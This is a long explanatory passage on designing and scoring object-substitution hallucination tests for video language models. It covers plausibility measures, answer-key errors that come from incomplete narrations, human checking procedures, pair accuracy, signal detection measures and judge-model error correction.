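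These trap objects are very likely to be absent, which avoids most of the label errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE. But asking about a whiteboard in a living room, or a piano in a kitchen, doesn't test whether a model relies on context. GPT-4o answered 92.6% of the yes/no questions about objects correctly, but this is little evidence of whether it would have accepted an absent lamp or bookshelf. The 32-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT-Video answered yes to 86.3% of these questions and scored 63.0%.

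Other traps in *MESH* are more like the apple on the counter. If a man in a blue jacket walks into a room where a man in a gray T-shirt is sitting, the trap statement is that the man in the blue jacket is sitting. Both the man and the action are on screen, but the statement pairs them wrongly. The models did worse on these mixed traps, and on traps with a similar but false action, than on traps that used a person or an action from another clip. *MESH* had only 240 yes/no questions with mixed traps, compared with thousands for most other kinds.

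*MESH* also uses a kind of lookalike in its hardest questions about people, where the trap description keeps the type and color of a person's clothing and changes only finer details such as the sleeves, collar or glasses. InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters chose the right object from four options 94.9% of the time, but even the best models stayed below 70% on the hardest four-option questions about people. The questions differ in more than the type of trap, so this gap does not measure the effect of similarity alone. Still, a high score on unexpected objects is a poor guide to how well a model will do on the other questions.

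### Measuring plausibility

Whoever chooses a replacement usually asserts that it is plausible. With a large set of narrations, a tester can measure this instead. The first measure is a conditional probability, the share of an action's objects that are of a given kind:

P(object | action) = times people do the action to that object ÷ times they do the action to any object

If carrots make up 25% of what people peel in the narrations and bowls make up 25% of what they wash, P(carrot | peel) and P(bowl | wash) are both 0.25. By this measure, the carrot in a peeling question is as plausible as the bowl in a washing question.

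They differ in how common they are elsewhere. Suppose carrots are 5% of all handled objects and bowls are 20%. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares an object's share within the action with its share overall:

PMI = ln[P(object | action) ÷ P(object)]

For the carrot, 0.25 ÷ 0.05 = 5, and ln 5 = 1.61. For the bowl, 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25, and ln 1.25 = 0.22. A PMI of zero means the action does not change how likely the object is, and a negative PMI means the action makes the object less likely.

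A carrot is five times as likely to be the handled object when the action is peeling as it is across all actions, while a bowl is only a quarter more likely when the action is washing. If a model wrongly answers that the person washed a bowl, it may tend to say yes to bowls in any kitchen clip, as with POPE's popular objects. A wrong yes about peeling a carrot is more consistent with an association between peeling and carrots. These ratios help in choosing the question, but they aren't enough to establish why the model answered yes.

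PMI is misleading for rare objects. Suppose the narrations record 10,000 handled objects, 200 of which are peeled, and the only quince is one of those 200. The quince is 0.5% of peeled objects and 0.01% of all objects, so its PMI with peeling is ln 50 = 3.91. That is far above the carrot's 1.61, yet hardly anyone watching a person peel something would expect a quince. The tester should therefore require a reasonably high P(object | action) as well as a positive PMI, and ignore objects with very few records. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures in this way to choose false actions for questions about video.

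Both measures also depend on which clips the tester counts. In a workshop, people peel tape and stickers, so including workshop clips would lower the carrot's share of peeled objects. For a kitchen clip, counts from kitchens are more useful. Even these counts describe a collection of videos, not the model's training data, which the tester usually cannot inspect. Carrots may be more or less common in that data than in the narrations.

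Calculating P(object | action) for the true object too helps show how hard the test is. If potatoes are 40% of peeled objects and carrots 25%, a model that relies on expectations may still choose correctly when the clip shows potatoes and the question substitutes carrots. Substituting carrots for ginger, at perhaps 2%, is a harder test because the false object is more expected than the true one.

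### Faults to screen for

Some replacements are wrong in ways that neither measure detects. The simplest case is a synonym. If the narrator wrote "zucchini" and the replacement is "courgette", the swapped question still describes what happened, so a model that answers yes is right.

Broader and narrower names cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. When someone washes a frying pan, the answer to "Did the person wash the pan?" is still yes. Replacing "pan" with "frying pan" can fail too, because a narrator who wrote "pan" may have been looking at a frying pan. Neuhaus and Hein found such cases in POPE, where the labels were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. They marked these questions as ambiguous and removed them. In the potato clip, replacing "potato" with "sweet potato" would be ambiguous in the same way.

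An automatic filter can catch some of these. *MESH* checks its false statements about actions by converting text into vectors, which are similar for phrases with related meanings. It drops a false statement if its similarity to the true one exceeds 0.65. For object swaps, a strict threshold could remove good replacements along with the synonyms. "Turnip" may be close to "potato", for example, because both are root vegetables. For pairs like "pan" and "frying pan", a dictionary that records which names include others is a better tool, and a person can decide the doubtful cases.

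The action must also be possible with the new object, which rules out pairs such as peeling a kettle. P(object | action) is zero for impossible pairs, so a tester can start by removing every pair with that value. In a small collection, this will also remove some ordinary pairs that nobody recorded, such as peeling a parsnip.

The last fault is visible only across the whole set of questions. If the true objects are potatoes, cups and knives, and the replacements are salsify, ramekins and mandolines, then the answer is usually no when the object's name is rare. A model that answers no to rare words will score well without using the visual input. Madhyastha and colleagues found a flaw of this general kind in FOIL's captions.

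Choosing replacements that are about as common in text as the originals reduces the problem. Using each object equally often as an original and as a replacement reduces it further. For every clip in which "Did the person peel the carrot?" is a swapped question, the tester looks for another in which the person does peel a carrot, so that the word "carrot" doesn't predict the answer. Some objects will drop out because the collection has no clip in which anyone performs the required action on them.

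## Checking that the answer to the swapped question is no

The answer to an original question comes from somebody who watched the clip and wrote down that the person peeled a potato. Usually nobody has recorded that the person did not peel a carrot, so the question writer infers this because no narration mentions one.

In EgoIllusion, Seth and colleagues gave their annotators the videos, but guideline F.1 has no step for checking the clip to confirm that the replacement object is absent. If the person did peel a carrot and the narrator left it out, a model that correctly answers yes is marked wrong.

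### What narrations leave out

For EPIC-KITCHENS, 32 people filmed everything they did in their own kitchens for at least three days. Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2020) explain in *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* that the participants then watched their recordings and spoke a running commentary, which crowd workers transcribed. The 55 hours of video have 39,596 narrations, about one every five seconds, averaging 2.8 words each.

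Damen and colleagues warn that these narrations can be incomplete, because the participants chose which actions to mention. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them, since by the time they closed something their attention had moved to the next goal. The team allowed for this by scoring models only on narrated actions. This doesn't work for a swapped question, which asks about an action that nobody narrated.

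A narration can also mention the action without fully specifying the object. Two of the published extracts are "throw something into the bin" and "stir vegetables and tofu". Neither would justify a "no" to a question about carrots, because the "something" or the vegetables could be carrots.

For *Ego4D*, two annotators independently described each five-minute clip, concentrating on the camera wearer. One could catch what the other missed, but both could still skip the same brief or routine action, and brief actions are common. In the part of the collection where annotators marked start and end times, 22.4% of activities lasted less than three seconds.

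Some newer collections are more thorough. Participants in *HD-EPIC* (2025) paused the video to describe every action they noticed, including how and why they did it where relevant. 81% of its narrations are unique sentences, compared with 22% in Ego4D and 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS, which suggests that its descriptions are much more specific. But *EgoTools* (2026), which covers tool use, did not require participants to narrate every visible action. Testers should therefore read the narrators' instructions before treating a missing narration as a "no".

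### Four faults

In the simplest kind of error, the event happened but the narrator didn't mention it. For example, someone spends four seconds peeling a carrot between peeling two potatoes, and the narrator says only "peel potatoes". The answer key then lists "no" for "Did the person peel a carrot?", and the only way to find the mistake is to watch the clip.

The replacement may also be a synonym for the original word, as with zucchini and courgette. Synonyms are more likely when the words come from narrations. EPIC-KITCHENS participants narrated in their own words, using five languages between them, and crowd workers translated the narrations into English.

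If the object is too small to identify or hidden, such as a vegetable covered by a hand throughout, the "no" may be true, but viewers cannot confirm it from the footage. This is a particular risk with EgoIllusion's partly hidden objects. It also affects original questions, because EPIC-KITCHENS participants knew what they had peeled and could name a vegetable that the camera never showed clearly. The crowd workers who later marked the start and end of each action could report that the action did not appear in the video.

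Finally, the action may not appear in the frames that the model receives. If a tester takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a five-minute clip, the frames are more than nine seconds apart, so the model can miss four seconds of peeling. It may then fail the original question about the potato for lack of evidence. The model can also miss the peeling of a carrot that nobody narrated, in which case it answers "no" and gets credit only because the answer key is wrong.

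In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model more than the usual 32 frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. Its accuracy rose by at least five percentage points on 18 of them. In a separate comparison with a smaller model, sharper images helped more than extra frames on 11 benchmarks and less on three. A person who checks the full-resolution video may therefore have evidence that the model did not receive.

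### How Neuhaus and Hein relabelled POPE

The photograph benchmark POPE has a firmer basis for its "no" answers than narrations provide. It derives them from the labels in MS-COCO, whose annotators were supposed to label whichever of 80 kinds of object appeared in each photograph. If one of those kinds has no label in a photograph, it should be absent.

The relabelling by Neuhaus and Hein, in which two people agreed on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question, shows how often this holds.

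| POPE's answer | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random objects | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular objects | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial objects | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all three sets | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

When "no" was the wrong answer, the object was usually easy to miss. The first annotators had overlooked people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. Most wrong "yes" answers came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli.

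Neuhaus and Hein then rescored 17 models with the corrected labels, leaving out the ambiguous questions. In the new ranking by average F1, POPE's main score, the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5 fell from first to tenth, and the 78-billion-parameter version rose from twelfth to second. Only 4.4 points had separated first from last in the original ranking, so small changes in score were enough to reorder it.

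Most of the change came from the "yes" questions. Under the old labels, the larger InternVL2.5 missed 254 of 1,500 objects. Under the new ones it missed about 78 of 1,180, because many of the objects it had supposedly missed were absent or debatable. The wrong-yes rates hardly changed. The larger model's went from 4.3% to 3.9%, and the smaller model's from 14.4% to 13.9%. The larger model was much better at rejecting absent objects under both sets of labels, but errors in the old "yes" labels had hidden this in the combined score. A tester who checks only the swapped questions could misjudge how two video models compare for the same reason.

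Wrong "yes" labels can also hide hallucinations. Under the old labels, a model that accepted the scooter as a motorcycle was marked correct. On the random set, the larger InternVL2.5 had 12 wrong "yes" answers under the old labels and 33 under the corrected ones. On the adversarial set, where more of the "no" labels were doubtful, the count fell from 112 to 85.

### Audits of video benchmarks

*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) reports an audit of LVBench, which has 1,549 multiple-choice questions about 103 long videos. Thirty-four annotators from an outside company each wrote an answer and noted where the evidence was in the video before seeing the official answer. The audit dropped 19 questions as unanswerable and changed the official answer for 313 of the other 1,530, or 20.5%.

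That figure probably overstates how often the answer key was plainly wrong. In 94 cases (6.1%), the annotators chose a different one of the original options. In the other 219, they rewrote the correct option, which could fix either a serious error or a minor one. With the corrected answers, the accuracy of Gemini 3.6 Flash rose only from 84.1% to 84.9%. A system that searches the video in several steps rose from 82.2% to 86.3%, overtaking Gemini.

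*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) uses a check that is closer to what object swaps need. Some questions in this benchmark contain a false detail about a clip, and an annotator watched each clip with sound to judge whether the detail was false. The researchers re-examined every question the annotator flagged and either repaired or restored it. But the form asked whether the "misleading premise" was valid, so the annotator knew the detail was supposed to be false. An annotator who expects the answer to be "no" may look less carefully for the swapped-in object.

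### Why wrong keys matter more for better models

Suppose a test has 100 swapped questions, and 5 of them are marked "no" in the answer key although the person did perform the action asked about. A model answers yes to 10 questions, including those 5. The measured wrong-yes rate is 10%. But the 5 yes answers to the faulty questions are right, so the true rate is 5 out of the 95 valid questions, or 5.3%.

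The next table keeps the same faulty key and varies the model. Each model correctly says yes to the 5 faulty questions.

| Wrong yes answers to the 95 valid questions | True rate | Measured rate | Share of counted errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20.0% | 24% | 21% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 6% | 83% |
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The faulty answer key makes little difference to the weakest model's score, but it accounts for every error counted against the best model. A model that makes no visual mistakes cannot get a hallucination rate below 5%, while one that answers "no" to every question gets 0%. Of two good models, the one that misses more of the unnarrated carrots will seem to hallucinate less.

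Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that wrong labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were concentrated among the images that models failed. In the validation set, 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images that all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong on. A tester who makes a benchmark harder by keeping only the swapped questions that models fail is therefore likely to also keep some questions with wrong answers in the key. The tester has to check the answers after selecting the questions, or make sure the check covers every question kept.

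The check should cover the questions where models disagree with the key and a random sample of the rest. The disagreements can reveal objects, such as a carrot, that the narrators left out but models detected. The random sample is needed to estimate how many objects were missed by both.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the useful parts of these audits.

1. Two people who did not write the questions check each one separately, without seeing the key, the narrations or each other's answers. The tester mixes original and swapped questions and keeps the two halves of a pair apart, so that neither gives the other away.
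2. Each checker watches the whole clip at full resolution and can pause and rewind. For a "yes", the checker notes the time at which the action happens. A "no" has no such moment to point to, which is why the checker cannot stop early.
3. The checker answers "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Without the third option, people have to guess about hidden objects, and two guesses will often agree.
4. The tester keeps a swapped question if both checkers answer "no". If both answer "yes", the person did peel a carrot, and the question needs a new replacement object and a new check. If they disagree, or either cannot tell, the tester removes the question. The original question goes through the same check with "yes" as the required answer, and when one half of a pair goes, so does the other.
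5. Someone looks at the exact frames the model will receive and confirms that they are enough to answer the original question.
6. The tester publishes the number of questions removed and the reasons, along with model scores before and after the removal.

The original questions also help measure how careful the checkers are. If they overlook 8% of the brief actions that narrators recorded, they probably overlook some unnarrated ones too. A second checker can catch some of what the first misses, but both may miss the same two seconds of peeling, so the answer can be wrong even when they agree.

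Comparing scores before and after removing doubtful questions shows whether a result depends on them. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) reports a result that did not. One model led another by about five points at picking correct answers about videos, and its lead was 5.5 points on the 385 videos whose reference answers two outside annotators had both confirmed.

Removing the disputed questions also removes many of the hardest ones, such as those about small or half-hidden objects. The remaining questions have more reliable answers but are easier, and the scores apply only to actions that people can identify with confidence.

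Watching a full two-minute clip twice for each of 1,000 swapped questions takes about 67 hours, or less if several questions share a clip. A tester without that much time can check a random sample, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. *CHIRP* (2025) examined 100 questions from GQA, an image benchmark, and found 9 wrong answers in the key. Its 95% confidence interval for the error rate of the whole benchmark is 3.4% to 14.6%. If the true error rate is near 5%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four points either way, almost as large as the rate itself. With a sample of 1,000, the margin is about 1.4 points.

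### Reading a human score

The tester should also report a human score on the finished test, from people who took no part in the checking. Reviewers of *Video-MME-v2* (2026) checked the questions, helped confirm the corrections and then answered all the questions to produce the human score, so that score may partly reflect what they already knew about the answer key.

Human accuracy does not measure how much of the answer key is correct. People scored roughly 88% on object identification in EgoIllusion, but some of the remaining 12% may be their own mistakes, since people lose concentration, miss brief actions and mistake one vegetable for another. The key could also contain errors even if people scored 100%, because people who overlook the carrot will agree with a key that also omits it.

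The individual answers are more informative than their average. If three people independently answer "yes" to a swapped question and point to the same moment in the clip, the answer key is almost certainly wrong. If one says "yes" and two say "no", the question may be hard.

Models can also score higher than humans. On the 840 difficult questions that Song and colleagues selected for Video-Index, human volunteers scored 55.0%, while GPT-6-Astra, using video search tools, scored 79.3%. Random errors in the answer key could not explain most of the points the volunteers lost, because those errors would have lowered the model's score too. But another AI model had verified the answers, and two models can make the same mistake, so the higher score does not establish that the key is right.

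## Scoring the pairs

Plain accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly, can hide the error that object swaps target, even when the answer key is reliable. The table shows results on 100 question pairs for two invented models, A and B, and for two ways of answering without watching the clip.

| | Model A | Model B | Always yes | Coin flips (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 60 | 60 | 0 | 25 |
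| Yes to both | 35 | 4 | 100 | 25 |
| No to both | 4 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Both answers wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| Plain accuracy | 79.5% | 79.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Pair accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0% | 25% |
| Yes to original questions | 95% | 64% | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong yes to swapped questions | 36% | 5% | 100% | 50% |

A and B have the same plain and pair accuracy, but A answers yes to the carrot question seven times as often as B. B also answers no for 36% of the events that did happen. Neither accuracy figure shows this difference, because both count a wrong yes and a wrong no equally.

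Pair accuracy exposes a model that always says yes, because that model scores zero. The 25% chance level, which also applied to EgoIllusion's paired experiment, assumes that a model guesses yes and no equally often. A model that randomly answers yes 90% of the time gets both answers right in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs.

Some real models resemble A and B. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, Chen, Mahmood and Dras (2026) asked models to accept or reject a true answer about a video and, separately, a copy of that answer with one detail altered, such as an object, number or action. Across 800 such pairs, Qwen3-Omni accepted 98% of the true answers and 52% of the altered ones, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 accepted 56% and 5%. Their plain accuracies were close, at 73% and 75%.

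LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an older model, had a plain accuracy of 49% in the same test but got both answers right in only 2% of pairs. It gave the same answer to both versions in about 94% of pairs, which is the usual reason for a pair accuracy far below 25%.

### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for analysing yes/no decisions, summarises a model's answers with two numbers. The sensitivity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the model distinguishes original questions from swapped ones, and the criterion c measures its bias towards answering yes or no.

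d′ = z(yes rate on original questions) − z(yes rate on swapped questions)

c = −[z(yes rate on original questions) + z(yes rate on swapped questions)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes 1.64 and 36% becomes −0.36. For model A:

d′ = 1.64 − (−0.36) = 2.00

c = −(1.64 − 0.36) ÷ 2 = −0.64

A d′ of zero means the model answers yes equally often to both kinds of question, and a negative c means it leans towards yes. Model B also has a d′ of 2.00, but its c is +0.64, so by this measure A and B discriminate equally well and differ only in how readily they answer yes. The same calculation gives Qwen3-Omni a d′ of 2.0 and a c of −1.1, and Gemma 4 a d′ of 1.8 and a c of +0.7.

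The separation assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence for yes, and that the model says yes when the evidence passes a fixed threshold. It also assumes that the evidence is normally distributed across questions, with a higher average for original questions but the same spread for both kinds. If the spreads differ, d′ changes when the threshold moves, so it can't reliably compare two models with different leanings. The spreads can easily differ when a test mixes replacements, since a turnip may produce much more evidence for yes than a cucumber. Calculating d′ separately for each type of replacement reduces the problem.

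The criterion, c, also doesn't show why a model leans toward yes or no. If seeing a kitchen adds equal evidence for yes to the potato and carrot questions, the answers change just as they would with a lower threshold, so this context prior looks like yes-bias in c. If the kitchen adds more evidence for the carrot than for the potato, d′ falls instead, as it would if the model saw poorly. Distinguishing these causes requires extra conditions, such as the no-video control or the negated questions in MoHallBench.

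Perfect scores are a problem because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add half a yes and half a no to each set of answers. A model that gives no wrong yes answers to 100 swapped questions then has a wrong-yes rate of 0.5 ÷ 101, or about 0.5%. With so few errors, d′ depends heavily on this adjustment, so the raw counts are more informative.

### How certain a score is

The standard error of a pair accuracy p over n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For an accuracy of 60% on 100 pairs, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

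Several pairs about one clip carry less information than the same number about different clips, since a dark or shaky clip can spoil them all. If each clip has m pairs and results within a clip have correlation r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r). With 20 clips, five pairs per clip and a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 7.3 points.

A tester can avoid estimating the correlation by repeatedly drawing videos at random with replacement, keeping each video's pairs together, and recalculating the score each time. Chen and colleagues did this with 10,000 draws from their 436 videos, which had 800 pairs in total. FIFA, a program that splits an answer into single facts and checks each against the video, had a pair accuracy of 34.6%, with an interval of 31.3% to 38.0%. The simple formula gives almost the same interval because the average video had fewer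 than two pairs. With five or ten pairs per video, the difference could be large.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models answer the same questions, only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to rank them.

Suppose a third model, C, gets 68 pairs right, eight more than A. This could happen if only C is right on 13 pairs and only A is right on 5. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 pairs would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. The lead would also be eight pairs if only C were right on 9 and only A on 1, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two totals alone, so testers should release the answers to individual questions.

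This method, McNemar's test, also works for wrong yes answers. Models A and B have equal pair accuracy, but A gave 36 wrong yes answers and B gave 5. Even if they never erred on the same question, a split of 36 to 5 would be almost impossible by chance. Where several pairs share a clip, the tester should instead resample whole clips, keeping both models' answers together, and measure how much the difference between the models varies.

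### Paired scores on VideoHallucer

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a video benchmark with 1,800 questions about 948 videos, uses pair accuracy as its main score. Each pair has a basic question and a "hallucinated" one with false content, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. The rule is meant to keep a model from becoming more resistant to false content but worse at basic understanding.

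Only part of the benchmark resembles object substitution. One of its five categories changes a subject, an object or the relation between them. The others concern the order and length of events, visual details, and two kinds of claim that the video doesn't support. These are some of the 2024 results over all five:

| Tested | Basic questions right | Hallucinated questions right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
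| VideoChatGPT | 92.8% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| VideoChat2 | 29.7% | 25.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| PLLaVA (34 billion parameters) | 90.8% | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 74.2% | 53.3% |
| People | 90.0% | 88.8% | 85.0% |

VideoChatGPT answered yes to nearly every question, which would make it look strong on the basic questions alone. GPT-4o scored lower than PLLaVA on the basic questions but had the highest score of any model on pairs. In the category with changed objects and relations, GPT-4o scored 66%, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 52%, even though LLaVA-1.5 is an image model that received only the middle frame.

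Wang and colleagues also report two measures of bias. The first is the share of yes answers minus the share of questions whose right answer is yes. It would be +15.5 points for model A and −15.5 for model B. The second is the share of wrong answers that are yes, which would be 88% for A and 12% for B.

VideoChat2 failed 74% of the hallucinated questions, where a wrong answer should be a yes. If all those failures had been yes answers, they would have made up about half of all its errors, but on the second measure, yes answers made up only 15%. Many of its replies were therefore probably neither yes nor no, and the scoring counted them as errors. Reading 74% as the rate of wrong yes answers would greatly overstate how often the model accepted false content.

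*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 976 pairs, scored under the same rule and averaged over the five categories. Qwen2.5-VL scored 46.5% with 3 billion parameters and 52.0% with 7 billion, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 26.4%. The paper's method, which changes how a model chooses its words without retraining it, raised the larger Qwen model's score to 53.3%.

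That gain amounts to about 13 pairs, and the results table has no error bars. If the method changed the outcome of only 30 pairs, a net gain of 13 would be good evidence of an improvement. If it changed 100, with about 56 improving and 43 getting worse, chance could easily explain the gain.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Video-LLaVA scored 17.8% in the 2024 results and 27.9% in Cai and colleagues' results, with no hallucination-reducing method applied. The scoring rule was the same, so the difference probably comes from the set-up, such as the prompt, the choice of frames or how the replies were read.

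The scoring rule sometimes changes between models in the same paper. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports pair accuracy for models based on LLaVA, but only accuracy on the hallucinated questions for Qwen models. Model A would score 60% on pair accuracy and 64% on the hallucinated questions, while model B would score 60% and 95%.

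*VADER* (Xing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 77.9% for the newer Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, against 46.4% and 51.4% for two LLaVA models. On claims that are true of the world but absent from the video, Qwen3-VL scores 61.5% and the LLaVA models score 15% and 16.5%. Qwen3-VL may be that much better, but the scores may also have been calculated under different rules, so 77.9% is weak evidence that pair accuracy has risen that much.

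"Pair accuracy" can also refer to different groups of answers. In *No Place to Hide*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate one score for getting a question right on both videos of a matched pair and another for getting every question about a single video right, then take a weighted average of the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49% on this average and people scored 74%, but neither figure is comparable with a VideoHallucer score.

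### Yes/no questions and multiple choice

A tester could instead ask which vegetable the person peeled and offer the potato, the carrot and two others as answers. Models usually score higher in this format. *VIDHALLUC* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) used both formats to test ten models on the main action in short clips. In the yes/no version, the model had to accept an action for the clip that showed it and reject the same action for a similar clip that did not. In the multiple-choice version, it chose among the true action, the action from the similar clip and two actions made up by GPT-4o.

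Most models scored at least 20 percentage points higher on multiple choice. VideoLLaMA2 rose from 50% to 84%, and the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT-Video rose from 27% to 78%. GPT-4o rose less, from 81% to 91%, and people scored about the same on both formats. The gap persists in some newer models. Xing and colleagues report a rise from 55% to 88% for Qwen3-VL.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the chance to compare options. A model that is shown the true action beside the false one can pick the better match, but with a yes/no question it must judge whether a single action matches well enough. Signal detection theory predicts the same effect. Models A and B both have a d′ of 2.0, which implies that each would choose correctly between the potato and the carrot about 92% of the time. Yet when the carrot appears alone, A answers yes to 36% of swapped questions. Multiple choice removes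 the effect of yes-bias because a model cannot agree with every option.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The yes/no score appears to require two right answers, one for each clip, while the multiple-choice score requires only one. Li and colleagues also report a stricter multiple-choice score, which requires the right choice for both clips. On that score, only two of the ten models still do at least 20 points better on multiple choice than on yes/no, and GPT-4o's multiple-choice lead shrinks to 83% against 81%. But the stricter comparison favours the yes/no format, because random guessing would score 25% on yes/no and about 6% on two four-way choices. The data therefore support a real effect of format for several models, though its size is uncertain.

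For object swaps, multiple choice tests whether a model can identify the potato when someone names it, while the yes/no pair tests whether the model will accept a false suggestion. The yes/no pair is closer to what happens when a user asks about a carrot that was never there. A tester who uses multiple choice to avoid yes-bias therefore stops measuring whether the model accepts false suggestions.

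### Open answers and judge models

Scoring a reply to "How did the person peel the carrot?" requires deciding whether the reply treats the carrot as real. Testers often use another language model as the judge, as in EgoIllusion. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to check free descriptions against the recorded event. Wang and colleagues chose yes/no questions for VideoHallucer partly because a judge model can itself hallucinate.

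The judge's task is easiest when it has the right answer in writing, for example that the person peeled only a potato, because it then just has to compare two texts. But if the question asks about a carrot, the reply "they peel it with a knife" implies that the person peeled a carrot without naming it, and "they peel a vegetable" leaves this unclear. The tester needs a rule for such replies before scoring begins.

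A judge that checks the reply against the footage can make the same mistake as the model under test, such as accepting a carrot because the scene is a kitchen. If both models make that mistake, the results won't show it. Judges differed widely in tests by Chen and colleagues. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 85% of the altered answers and 2% of the true ones, GPT-5 rejected 93% of the altered answers and 16% of the true ones, and FIFA rejected 89% and 56%. The general-purpose models were instructed to reject anything the video did not fully support, which may explain some of GPT-5's high rejection rates.

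These differences can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. If 20% of a model's open answers were hallucinated and the judges made errors at the rates above, the measured rate would be 18% with Gemini 3 Flash, 32% with GPT-5 and 62% with FIFA. The altered answers in that test were designed to be hard to spot, so the judges' error rates may differ for ordinary replies.

To find a judge's error rates, people can label a random sample of replies by hand, including replies that the judge accepted. The tester can then correct the reported rate:

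true rate = (reported rate − share of good answers rejected) ÷ (share of bad answers rejected − share of good answers rejected)

For GPT-5, this is (31.7 − 16.4) ÷ (92.8 − 16.4), which recovers the 20%. The correction works only if the judge has the same error rates for every model compared. A judge that is more lenient towards replies in its own style would not, so the hand-labelled sample should cover each model separately.

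### What to report

Even yes/no questions need a scoring rule for unusable replies. Cai and colleagues followed the conventions of two general video benchmarks. The first leaves out replies that the scoring program cannot parse, and the second counts them as wrong. In their main results on the first benchmark, at least 99.7% of replies could be parsed, so the choice of rule made almost no difference, but it could decide the result for a model like VideoChat2.

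A minimal report on model A, assuming 100 clips with one pair each, would contain:

- **Yes rates:** 95% on original questions and 36% on swapped questions.
- **Answer patterns:** 60 pairs with both answers right, 35 with yes to both, 4 with no to both and 1 with both wrong. No replies were unusable.
- **Pair accuracy:** 60%, where coin flips would give 25%.
- **Uncertainty:** a standard error of 4.9 points for pair accuracy and 4.8 points for the rate of wrong yes answers.

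## Testing whether context caused the wrong yes

Model A answered yes to 36% of the swapped questions, and there are at least five possible explanations. The kitchen may have biased it towards detecting a carrot. It may lean towards yes whatever the question, or it may have been unable to make out the potato. The frames it received may have skipped the peeling. The wording may also have led it to answer yes, since "Did the person peel the carrot?" implies that there was a carrot.

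A tester can separate these explanations by asking more about the same clip.

| Possible cause | Extra question | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Context prior | Did the person peel the garlic? (fits the scene, looks different) | Many more yes answers than for an object foreign to kitchens |
| Yes-bias | Did the person peel the bumper sticker? (foreign to kitchens) | About as many yes answers as for the carrot |
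| Poor recognition | Did the person peel the turnip? (looks like a potato) | Many more yes answers than for the garlic |
| Missed frames | The same questions, with more frames from the clip | The wrong yes answers become rarer |
| Acceptance of what the question presupposes | Was there a carrot in the clip? | The model answers no, after answering yes about the peeling |

The causes can also combine. For example, a model that cannot make out the vegetable may guess based on what people usually peel in a kitchen. The extra questions therefore show which causes matter on average over many clips, but they can rarely identify the cause of a single answer.

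### The three-question set

The most useful addition is a third question about an object foreign to kitchens. The set for the potato clip is then:

- Did the person peel the potato? (yes)
- Did the person peel the carrot? (no)
- Did the person peel the bumper sticker? (no)

People do peel bumper stickers, so the model can't reject the third question as absurd, as it could with a piano.

Suppose the model wrongly says yes to 36% of the carrot questions and 8% of the bumper sticker questions. Nothing in the kitchen suggests a bumper sticker, so yes-bias can explain about 8 points of the carrot rate. The other 28 points must have another cause, because a constant tendency to say yes would raise both rates equally.

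This subtraction treats yes-bias as a fixed number of extra yes answers. If the bias is instead a lowered threshold for answering yes, as in signal detection theory, it adds more yes answers where the evidence is close to the threshold. Moving model A's threshold to neutral would reduce its wrong yes answers from 36% to about 16% for carrots and from 8% to about 2% for bumper stickers. The gap would shrink from 28 points to 14. Yes-bias can therefore widen a gap between the two objects only if one already exists.

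The closest published match, *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026), pairs each photograph with three objects: one that is present, a random one that is absent, and a plausible one that is absent but often occurs with the objects in the picture. For a baseball scene, these were a bat, a statue and a baseball cap. Molmo-7B-D, an open model, wrongly accepted 14% of the random objects and 39% of the plausible ones as present. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rates were 2% and 13%.

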